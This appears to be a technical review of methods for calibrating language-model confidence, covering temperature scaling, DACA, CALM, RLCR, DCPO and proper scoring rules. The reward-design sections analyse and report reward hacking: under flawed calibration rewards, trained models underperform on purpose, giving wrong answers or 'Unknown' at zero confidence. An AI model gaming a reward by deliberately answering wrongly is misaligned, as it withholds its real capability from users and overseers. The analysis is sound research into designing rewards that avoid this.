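Temperature scaling can't change AUROC when questions have two options, but it can when they have more. Researchers often say that it can't change AUROC at all. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, write that AUROC "is invariant to temperature scaling", although their questions had four options. Dividing the logits by T never changes which option comes first within a question, but with more than two options it can change which of two questions has the higher top probability.

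Consider two questions with these logits:

| Logits | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −10, −10) | 0.73 | 0.982 |
| (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.993 |

The top probability is 1 ÷ (1 + Σ exp(−gap ÷ T)), where the sum runs over the other options and each gap is the distance from the top logit. Suppose one question has a single close rival with a gap of 1, and a second question has three rivals with gaps of 1.5. The model is equally confident on both at T ≈ 0.46. At lower temperatures it is less confident on the first question because the closest rival matters most, and at higher temperatures it is less confident on the second because the number of rivals matters more. If the model is right on the first question and wrong on the second, confidence ranks the pair correctly at T = 1 and incorrectly at T = 0.25.

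Softening an overconfident model can also reverse which of two questions has the higher confidence. If all the logits were four times as large, the unscaled confidences would be 0.982 and 0.993, and a temperature of 4 would turn them into 0.73 and 0.60. This can't happen when each question has only two options, because there is only one gap between logits and the question with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every temperature.

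*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a similar example, in which confidences of 0.576 and 0.512 become 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3. Two confidence curves cross only at isolated temperatures, which is why the paper describes reordering as rare, but the order stays reversed after a crossing until the curves cross again, if they ever do. How many pairs switch therefore has to be measured, which can be done by reporting AUROC before and after scaling. Kumaran and colleagues report AUROC at their chosen temperature, so their figure is correct for the scaled confidences but may differ from the unscaled one.

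To preserve the ranking, a developer can apply the temperature to the log-odds of the top probability instead of to the option logits. Changing the ranking can also be useful. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) chooses the temperature that best ranks a classifier's predictions, rather than the one that best calibrates them.

### A temperature for each token

A single temperature works poorly for free-form answers, because only a few tokens in a response state the answer. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead trained one extra transformer layer to predict a temperature for every token from the model's last hidden state. The temperature changes the model's confidence in each token without changing which token ranks first.

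They trained the layer on Alpaca GPT-4, a set of general instructions and responses, so they needed no labels from the test tasks. When the model's top token matched the example, the loss favored a higher probability for that token. When it didn't, the target was a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, which lowered confidence. The table shows ECE and then the Brier score for two chat models from 2023. Confidence was measured from option probabilities on MMLU and average token probabilities on TriviaQA.

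| Model and test | No scaling | One temperature | Temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 0.298, 0.313 | 0.270, 0.295 | 0.125, 0.227 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.221, 0.239 | 0.187, 0.224 | 0.069, 0.217 |
| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 0.150, 0.200 | 0.065, 0.185 | 0.061, 0.200 |

The single temperature was also fitted on Alpaca GPT-4, which may be why it helped the smaller model so little. Vector scaling, which fits a separate multiplier for each token in the vocabulary, sometimes made calibration worse.

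Different answers get different temperatures, so the invariance result doesn't apply, and discrimination can improve or deteriorate. Xie, Chen and colleagues report no AUROC, but the last row suggests that discrimination got worse. Accuracy was the same in all three columns, and the per-token method cut ECE from 0.150 to 0.061 without lowering the Brier score, so a loss of resolution probably canceled the gain in reliability. The single temperature reached nearly the same ECE and lowered the Brier score.

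### The base model in place of labels

Labeled questions can be expensive, especially in fields such as medicine. Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), the method that Luo and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the base model's probabilities instead. If p_i is the base model's probability for option i and q_i(T) is the post-trained model's probability at temperature T, DACA chooses the T that minimizes the average of

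Σ p_i ln(p_i ÷ q_i(T))

over the questions on which both models choose the same option.

Fitting T only on questions where the two models agree matters because the base model's confidence is in its own answer, which may differ from the post-trained model's. In the planet example at the start, matching the base model would pull the post-trained model's confidence in Jupiter, the right answer, from 0.95 down toward 0.40. Including many such questions would make the temperature too high and leave the post-trained model underconfident, as Luo and colleagues found when they fitted T on all questions.

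They also state that if a question has k options and the base model gives the post-trained model's answer a probability below 1/k, the best temperature for that question is infinite. This is true for two options but not in general for four. Suppose the post-trained model's logits are (3, 2, 0, 0) and the base model's probabilities are (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0). The best temperature is about 1.6, because both models give little or no probability to the last two options, and an infinite temperature would make all four equally likely. The argument for leaving out disagreements doesn't require the best temperature to be infinite.

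Leaving out the questions where the two models disagree introduces a different bias. Suppose a base model gives its chosen answer a confidence of 0.6 on each of 100 questions and is right on 60. The post-trained model chooses the same answer on 50 of those 60 and on 15 of the other 40. The shared answer is right on 77% of the 65 questions where they agree, but DACA would still adjust the post-trained model's confidence toward 0.6. The method therefore assumes that the base model is calibrated on the questions where the models agree, and that the same temperature suits the questions it leaves out.

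DACA did about as well as temperature scaling with labels. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU and averaged the results. They used option probabilities as confidence. The table gives ECE and then the Brier score.

| Model | No scaling | DACA | Temperature with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164, 0.179 | 0.084, 0.144 | 0.087, 0.146 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237, 0.235 | 0.086, 0.154 | 0.097, 0.159 |
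| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162, 0.199 | 0.095, 0.174 | 0.086, 0.173 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129, 0.143 | 0.078, 0.120 | 0.084, 0.126 |

DACA's small lead on three models is probably due to the small number of labeled questions available for fitting in each subject. On MedMCQA, a larger set of medical exam questions, the two methods were nearly equal (0.039 and 0.041 for Qwen2.5 72B). DACA can also use a base model other than the one the post-trained model was built from. Three small base models from other developers each lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.080 or less.

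Luo and colleagues report no AUROC. They show that accuracy rises among answers above any given confidence threshold, but fewer answers exceed the threshold when confidence is lower, so the rise is not evidence that confidence ranks the answers better.

One of their tests bears on what preference tuning changes. They applied DACA to three successive checkpoints of Tulu 3 8B, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on MedMCQA:

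| Checkpoint | ECE, before → after scaling | Brier, before → after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 → 0.046 | 0.237 → 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 → 0.054 | 0.282 → 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 → 0.060 | 0.282 → 0.212 |

DPO raised the Brier score by 0.045, and temperature scaling removed the whole increase. If the three checkpoints were about equally accurate, DPO worsened only the reliability term. But these results don't include the checkpoints' accuracies, and higher accuracy after DPO could have hidden a loss of resolution.

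Tan and colleagues ran DACA independently on MMLU and found ECEs of 0.047 to 0.070 for three models that started between 0.107 and 0.257. Their own method, BaseCal, has the base model score the post-trained model's answer directly, so it can also use the questions on which the models disagree. Its ECEs were 0.038 to 0.047, and its Brier scores were 0.015 to 0.033 lower than DACA's. Calibration alone can't easily explain Brier gaps that large when both methods' ECEs are this small, so the base model's scores may also separate right answers from wrong ones better. The comparison is imperfect, however. A temperature fitted with labels left Qwen2.5 7B with an ECE of 0.226, far worse than DACA's 0.070, which suggests that the methods didn't start from the same measure of confidence.

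All of these methods need a well-calibrated base model, and Zollo and colleagues found that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models they tested. Their method replaces labels with whether a second response to the same question agrees with the first. Fitted over many questions, the isotonic curve estimates how often the model repeats an answer. This guarantees calibration to agreement but not to correctness, so a model that keeps repeating the same mistake will still look reliable.

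### Bilevel optimization

A temperature fitted on one kind of text may be wrong for another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the best temperature for Tulu 3 8B after DPO was 2.18 on multiple-choice questions but 0.53 on Alpaca's general instructions. Using 0.53 on the multiple-choice questions raised the model's confidence when it needed to be lowered. Tan and colleagues applied temperatures fitted on one set of factual questions to another, using four sets in all, and found that ECE rose by 0.089 on average. They attribute the rise to differences in accuracy between the sets.

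Jin and colleagues try to avoid the problem by changing the model as well as the scaling. Their method, CALM, uses bilevel optimization, in which one optimization problem sits inside another. The inner problem fine-tunes the model to predict the training responses. The outer problem adjusts a multiplier and a shift for every token in the vocabulary so that predictions on held-out questions have the highest possible entropy, meaning that they spread probability as widely as they can:

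maximize over α the average entropy of f(α, θ), where θ minimizes the training loss given α

Here α stands for the multipliers and shifts, θ for the model's weights and f for the resulting probabilities. The outer problem requires no labels and reduces the model's overconfidence, while the inner problem keeps its confidence from becoming low on every input. Solving the inner problem fully at every step would take too much computation, so CALM approximates the solution with 20 training steps on a copy of the model.

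The table shows ECE on a mix of general, medical and science questions. Accuracy is in brackets where it could change.

| Model | No scaling | Temperature from Alpaca | CALM from Alpaca | Temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.178 (66.8%) | 0.251 | 0.105 (64.5%) | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 (44.7%) | 0.095 | 0.038 (45.0%) | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 (59.7%) | 0.061 | 0.088 (59.0%) | 0.059 |
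| Mistral 7B | 0.335 (59.8%) | 0.274 | 0.082 (51.6%) | 0.056 |

CALM beat the Alpaca temperature on three of the four models, but an ordinary temperature fitted on similar labeled questions beat CALM on all four. CALM also lowered Mistral's accuracy by eight points. On free-form trivia, with confidence measured by agreement among samples, CALM trained on a different set of factual questions lowered the average ECE from 0.085 to 0.067.

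CALM's advantage is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Jin and colleagues chose its settings from a grid of 12 by picking the lowest ECE, apparently using the same results they report. Mistral's ECE averaged 0.149 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.121. Jin and colleagues report neither AUROC nor the Brier score, so it is unclear whether changing the model's weights affected discrimination.

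### Confidence that has collapsed

Rescaling based only on the old confidence gives answers with the same confidence the same new value, so it cannot separate them. In the object-counting test by Leng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B seemed to state maximum confidence every time. Recalibration could replace every confidence with the model's accuracy, 0.663. That would bring ECE to zero and lower the Brier score from 0.337 to 0.223, but the AUROC would still be 0.5.

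Token probabilities that are very close together may look identical after rounding. Confidences of 0.9999 and 0.99999 both round to 1.000, but their log-odds are 9.2 and 11.5, and dividing those by a temperature of 5 gives confidences of 0.86 and 0.91. Anyone who plans to recalibrate should therefore save the logits or unrounded log probabilities.

Separating answers that have exactly the same confidence score requires new information. Zollo and colleagues trained a small classifier on each model's last hidden state to predict whether further responses would agree with the first, and recalibrated the classifier's output with isotonic regression. Its AUROC was 0.708, compared with 0.647 for recalibrated token probabilities. Its ECE was slightly worse (0.084 against 0.069), but its Brier score was better (0.159 against 0.167).

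## Training models to report calibrated confidence

Unlike rescaling, training can change how a model converts its information about a question into a confidence score, so it can improve discrimination as well as calibration. But some of the methods below barely improve discrimination.

### Correcting the reward in preference tuning

Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs for the reward models' bias toward high stated confidence. Neither requires knowing which answers are right.

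The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. It takes pairs of a preferred and a rejected response and makes two copies of each response, one with a random high confidence score and one with a random low score. The reward model R then trains on the loss

−ln σ(R(preferred, high) − R(preferred, low)) − ln σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

Retraining teaches the reward model to favor high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. Ordinary PPO then uses this reward model.

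The second repair, PPO-C, keeps the old reward model and adjusts its scores. It removes the stated confidence from a response, obtains a reward r̂ for the rest, and compares r̂ with a running average r̄ of recent rewards. If *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is

r = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 1. If the model states full confidence, a response worth 1.5 earns 2 and a response worth 0.5 earns 0. If it states zero confidence, both earn 1.

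In tests on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both methods improved calibration (lower ECE) and discrimination (higher AUROC) compared with ordinary PPO, at similar or better accuracy. On school mathematics problems, PPO-M lowered Llama's ECE by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points, so higher accuracy probably explains less than half of the improvement in ECE.

However, neither reward is a proper score. The PPO-C reward is linear in *s*, so the best report is 1 for any response that the model predicts will beat the average and 0 for any other. PPO-M has a similar flaw. If raters prefer responses of a certain kind 60% of the time, its loss is lowest when the reward for a high confidence score is ln 1.5 greater than for a low one, so the language model maximizes its reward by always stating high confidence. Both methods also measure quality by what raters prefer, which may differ from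 what is true.

### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao, Hou and colleagues repair a model after preference tuning by fine-tuning it on multiple-choice questions from the relevant subject, using the log score of the correct option as the loss. A second version of the loss also trains the model to predict the question text, to teach it more about the subject. Xie and colleagues similarly applied SFT to a model after reinforcement learning, and the SFT improved both ECE and AUROC.

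Long fine-tuning can make a model more accurate but overconfident again. To prevent this, Xiao, Hou and colleagues add a penalty, which they update on each pass through the data:

1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's confidence in its top option.
2. Calculate the accuracy in each bin.
3. Train on the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty that pulls the model's confidence toward the accuracy of its bin.

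They justify the penalty with a theory of two regimes. Let a* be the accuracy of the most accurate model that has an ECE of zero. A model with accuracy *a* below a* is in the **calibratable regime**, where

0 ≤ ECE ≤ 2(a* − a)

and it can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A model above a* is in the **non-calibratable regime**, where

0 < ECE ≤ 2(a − a*)

If a* is 60%, a model with 70% accuracy must have some calibration error, and the upper limit on that error is 0.2. The proof shows only that some model at each accuracy stays within the upper limit, and a badly trained model can exceed it.

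The non-calibratable regime consists of models with accuracy above a*, the accuracy of the most accurate calibrated model. Such models are uncalibrated by definition, but the definition doesn't show that any exist. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and overconfident. If we group its answers by stated confidence and replace each confidence with the group's success rate, ECE falls to zero and accuracy stays at 70%, provided that no group does worse than guessing. The non-calibratable regime is therefore nearly empty if this rescaling counts as part of the model. The theory is more useful as a description of what fine-tuning can reach without rescaling.

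Xiao, Hou and colleagues report that ECE fell from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065 across models. With temperature scaling, three of these models had an ECE between 0.067 and 0.113. Calibration clearly improved, but the researchers report no measure of discrimination.

### Fine-tuning on the Brier score

A more direct approach is to train the model on a proper score of its stated confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this without reinforcement learning. After the model has answered a question, they read the probability q_i that it gives to each possible confidence *i* from 0 to 100. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

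Σ q_i (y − i ÷ 100)²

This loss is the Brier score the model would get on average if it sampled its confidence from those probabilities. For answers that are right two-thirds of the time, the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on "67". The loss applies to an answer the model has already given, so the model can't lower it by choosing a worse answer.

Li, Wu and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on other questions from the same set:

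| Model | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.688 → 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.686 → 0.718 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.520 → 0.791 |

Discrimination improved for all three models, but only slightly for Qwen, which also remained badly overconfident. Ministral improved most, perhaps because its stated confidence was originally almost unrelated to whether its answers were correct.

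### A reward for correctness and calibration

Reinforcement learning can train the answer and the confidence together. *Beyond Binary Rewards* introduces a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what it may have got wrong, and a confidence *q*. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence:

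- Right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
- Wrong answer: −q²

One might worry that a model would give answers it knows to be wrong, because it could then state a confidence of 0 and be perfectly calibrated. The expected reward shows why this doesn't pay. If an answer is right with probability *p*, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − (p − q)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (p − q)²

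For any answer, the best report is q = p, which earns p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With an honest report, an answer that has a 60% chance earns 0.36, one with a 40% chance earns 0.16, and a deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

The log score breaks this argument. If the reward is correctness plus the log score, an honest report earns

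p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

| Chance of being right | Reward with the squared error | Reward with the log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a higher expected reward than an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success. The model therefore maximizes its reward by answering wrong on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for correctness would lower this threshold, but no finite bonus would remove it, because the log score has no lower limit.

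*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) nevertheless trains stated confidence with a log score. The reward is the logarithm of the confidence when the answer is right, and of one minus the confidence when the answer is wrong. The method clips confidence away from 0 and 1 to keep the penalty finite. The reward includes no bonus for correctness, so if it could influence the answers, it would favor ones that are certain to be wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* notes that such a reward can preserve accuracy if it is applied only to the confidence and the analysis preceding it.

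#### When a reward invites wrong answers

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to any pair of rewards f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where *c* is the stated confidence. If the pair is proper, the expected reward for an honest report changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). Extra effort therefore never lowers the expected reward as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence level. In a proper pair this difference never shrinks as confidence rises, so checking confidences near 0 is enough.

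RLCR passes this test because right and wrong answers both get a reward of 0 at confidence 0. But a bounded score isn't sufficient by itself. If the weight of the squared error is doubled, a right answer at confidence 0 gets −1 and a wrong one gets 0. A model then gets a higher expected reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0 on any question where its chance of being right is below 50%.

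Tan, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct with several of these rewards. The table shows accuracy on HotpotQA questions from which they removed two source texts. Questions are harder when more of the relevant texts are missing.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
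| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two flawed rewards that included correctness caused the largest relative drops in accuracy on the hardest questions, as the theory predicts. Some models learned to reply "Unknown" with confidence 0. Giving the log score a weight of about 0.19 kept accuracy close to its level under the correctness-only reward.

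The theory doesn't predict every outcome. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the unweighted log score lowered accuracy by only 2 to 6 points. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also found no collapse with the log score on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the squared error. Conversely, one reward that passes the test and penalizes overconfidence especially heavily lowered accuracy from 53% to 33% on easy problems in a harder mathematics set.

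Proper rewards can also differ in which errors they penalize most. Tan, Lin and colleagues trained models with a series of rewards that penalize overconfidence increasingly heavily, and the stricter rewards mostly produced less overconfident models. Their main comparison covers only accuracy and the difference between accuracy and average confidence, so it doesn't show how the choice of reward affects discrimination.

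### Results for RLCR

*Beyond Binary Rewards* compares RLCR with ordinary RLVR, both trained from the Qwen2.5 7B base model. It also tests a separate classifier, a second copy of the base model trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right. Confidence is either the number the model states or the classifier's output. The mathematics results are averages over three problem sets.

| Test and method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
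|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLVR and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics, RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics, RLVR and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics, SFT and RLCR | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

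RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination over RLVR, with almost no loss of accuracy. Its advantage over the classifier is less clear. RLCR did slightly better on HotpotQA, but the classifier was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones on mathematics. RLCR matched the classifier's AUROC only after a short round of SFT on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model. A practical drawback of the classifier is that it requires running a second large model.

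The HotpotQA results also include a confidence measure that takes less compute, the RLVR model's average token probability over its answer. Its AUROC was 0.72, higher than RLCR's 0.69. Its ECE was 0.36, but recalibration on labeled questions could have removed most of that error. The results don't include a recalibrated version, so they don't show that RLCR gives better confidence on HotpotQA than ordinary RLVR followed by recalibration. On mathematics, the same measure had an AUROC of only 0.52, so recalibrating it would have helped much less.

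For two other models trained on HotpotQA, RLCR mainly improved calibration, and the gain in discrimination was smaller. OLMo 2 7B Instruct and Qwen3 8B both reached an AUROC of 0.58 with RLCR, compared with 0.51 and 0.53 with RLVR. OLMo's ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09, but its Brier score of 0.24 was no better than if it had always stated its overall accuracy of 61.3%. Qwen3's Brier score of 0.28 was worse than that of a constant forecast.

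Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis, and omitting the analysis shortened its responses by more than half.

### The claimed conflict between accuracy and calibration

Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward like RLCR's must involve a trade-off. Their proof considers one question. Let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence attached to each response. Accuracy is the average of R, and the model's overall confidence is the average of φ. If overall confidence exceeds accuracy, and R and φ have a positive covariance, they prove that

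(accuracy gradient) · (calibration gradient) = −k × Cov(R, φ) < 0

Here k is the rate at which the calibration loss rises with confidence. The inner product on the left measures distance by how much the response probabilities change. If it is negative, the steepest step toward better calibration lowers accuracy. Intuitively, this happens because the model lowers its average confidence by writing fewer high-confidence responses, which are right more often than the rest.

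The result depends on some strong assumptions. First, the proof treats accuracy as a fixed target when it calculates the calibration gradient. But an overconfident model can also close the gap by becoming more accurate. If the calibration loss is the squared difference between confidence *c* and accuracy *a*, including this effect changes the inner product to

2(c − a) × Var(R) × (1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average confidences on right and wrong responses. These lie between 0 and 1, so the product can't be negative for an overconfident model, and the conflict disappears.

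Second, the loss compares two averages, while RLCR scores each response against its own outcome. If a model always states a confidence of 0.9, the squared-error penalty is 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, so even the calibration part of the reward is higher for right answers.

Third, a conflict between gradients wouldn't rule out improving both accuracy and calibration. A model that states its confidence after answering can keep the answer and change only the stated confidence. The proof shows at most that taking the steepest path to calibration reduces accuracy, and RLCR's reward is highest for a model that is both as accurate as possible and calibrated.

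#### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues propose Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) as a remedy. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The tokens before the marker receive only the usual reward for correctness, and those after it receive only a separate reward for calibration, although both rewards update the same weights.

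The target for confidence depends partly on *m*, the success rate of the responses that GRPO samples for the question:

target = 0.5 × m + 0.5 × R

The confidence reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and this target. The success rate is a steadier signal than a single outcome, and R encourages the model to distinguish its right and wrong responses to the same question.

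Tan, Lin and colleagues point out that this reward isn't proper. Suppose a model solves a question in 70% of its attempts and can't tell which ones succeeded. The target is 0.85 for right responses and 0.35 for wrong ones, so the model minimizes its average absolute error by always stating 0.85. With squared error, the best report would be 0.70. Ma and colleagues' proof that separate training leads to calibrated confidence assumes a strictly proper score, so it doesn't cover their own reward.

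DCPO still worked well in practice. For Qwen3 8B on five mathematics tests, average ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR and 0.372 for the stated confidence of a model trained with ordinary GRPO. Discrimination also improved, with an AUROC on MATH-500 of 0.861 for DCPO, 0.782 for RLCR and 0.475 for ordinary GRPO.

#### Does RLCR lose accuracy?

Ma and colleagues found that RLCR was less accurate than ordinary GRPO in every group of tests, while DCPO was not:

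| Model and tests | GRPO | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3 14B, mathematics | 64.3% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 14.1% | 10.6% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, programming | 51.4% | 48.2% | 51.5% |

The first row exaggerates RLCR's accuracy loss relative to GRPO. Asking the GRPO model to state its confidence lowered its accuracy from 60.4% to 57.4%, only 0.9 points above RLCR. When both models stated their confidence, RLCR was more accurate on three of the five tests and less accurate on the two small AIME tests. But this doesn't explain why DCPO, which also states its confidence, was 4.3 points more accurate than RLCR. Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 also fell from 36.3% under GRPO to 28.8% under RLCR, which is too large a drop to dismiss as noise from a small test.

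In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by contrast, RLCR's accuracy was at most 0.9 points below RLVR's on the kind of question used in training. Using the same reward, Tan, Lin and colleagues found similarly small differences on most of their tests and a loss of about two points on the harder mathematics problems. The combined reward therefore doesn't always cause a large loss of accuracy, but it can under some training conditions.

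The training algorithm may explain the disagreement. The RLCR experiments and those of Tan, Lin and colleagues used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, whereas Ma and colleagues describe GRPO with that division. Dividing changes the relative weight of correctness and calibration from one question to the next. For instance, if all the responses to a question are wrong, only their confidences differ, and the division can turn small differences in calibration into a strong training signal. Nobody has tested this explanation.

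Separating the rewards also does not guarantee better discrimination. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tested a version that started from a finished RLVR model and applied the squared-error reward only to the analysis and confidence. On HotpotQA, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, so nearly all the improvement was in calibration. DCPO may have done better because it trains reasoning and confidence together from the start.

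### Five proper scores compared

All strictly proper scores reward the same honest report, but they penalize errors differently. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of score affects what a model learns. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to predict events from news articles published before a cutoff date. For each question, the model stated the probability that an event would happen by a certain date.

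Here the outcome is whether the event happened, not whether the model's own answer was right. The model can't make its forecasts easier by failing on purpose, so even the log score is safe to use without a reward for correctness. The uncertainty term is also the same for every model. It is about 0.204, since 28.5% of the test events happened.

The rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two scores from the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The beta family lets the designer choose where on the probability scale errors matter most. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) those near 0.5. The table shows results on 965 questions, with five forecasts for each.

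| Reward | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Every reward improved all three measures, but the gains in AUROC were small. Four of the five rewards cut ECE by about half or more. Beta(8,8) barely improved ECE, perhaps because that score gives little weight to errors at low probabilities, where many of the trained models' forecasts fell.

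#### Bias, information and noise

Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide the improvement in the Brier score into three parts. The model treats each forecast as a signal about the event. **Bias** is a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low. **Information** is how closely the signal follows the outcome. **Noise** is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

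These parts don't correspond exactly to Murphy's terms. Bias worsens reliability and information raises resolution, but noise can harm both, because it makes forecasts too extreme and scrambles their order. The estimated size of each part depends on the statistical model, which assumes normally distributed signals. The table gives each part's contribution as a percentage of the Brier score before training, with positive numbers for improvements.

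| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Lower bias was the largest part of the gain under four of the rewards and tied for the largest under Beta(8,8). The log and Brier rewards produced almost the same total improvement, but the log reward made forecasts steadier while the Brier reward made them more informative.

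Each reward had only one training run, so Turtel and colleagues trained the log and Brier versions three times each as a check. The average AUROC was 0.7395 for both, so the Brier reward's lead in the first table was probably due to chance. The log reward again had the lower average ECE, at 0.043 against 0.066. The difference between information and noise also remained, although three runs per reward is a small sample.

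Two models can have the same AUROC even if one has more information, because extra noise in its forecasts can cancel the advantage. Combining several forecasts reduces noise, so it should help the noisier model more. In the first set of runs, taking the median of five forecasts raised AUROC from 0.751 to 0.771 for the Brier reward and from 0.741 to 0.752 for the log reward. The Brier reward may therefore suit someone who can run several forecasts per question, while the log reward may suit someone who acts on a single forecast.

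## Whether the gains carry over to unfamiliar subjects

Training on a proper score can improve a model's confidence estimates on questions like those it trained on, but users will also ask about subjects the training left out. Either calibration or discrimination can carry over to a new subject without the other, because they depend on different knowledge.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

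Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built a benchmark called EDB-Bio from published biological data. Each question states a hypothesis and gives the results of up to 16 other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant. The model states the probability that one further experiment, whose result it can't see, supports the hypothesis. The hypotheses come from three domains:

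- Drug responses: a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells.
- Gene dependency: a line of cancer cells needs a particular gene to grow.
- Genetics: a genetic variant shifts a human trait in a stated direction.

Each domain has 32,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions. Igoe and colleagues chose the questions so that the hidden experiment supports half the hypotheses in every domain. The outcome doesn't depend on the model, so the uncertainty term is 0.25 for every model and domain, which is also the Brier score of a constant forecast of 0.5.

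### Good ranking on a poor probability scale

In July 2026, Igoe and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 without special training. Both ranked the hypotheses well above chance, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752 averaged over the three domains. But their Brier scores were 0.288 and 0.277, worse than the constant forecast. Only Opus 5 in genetics beat that forecast, with a score of 0.202.

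The underconfidence the paper reports is in the hypotheses, not in the models' own answers. A model that gives a probability of 0.1 to hypotheses that turn out right 40% of the time has too little confidence in them and too much confidence that they are wrong. This bias toward "no" is different from hesitancy, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the overconfidence usually seen in language models.

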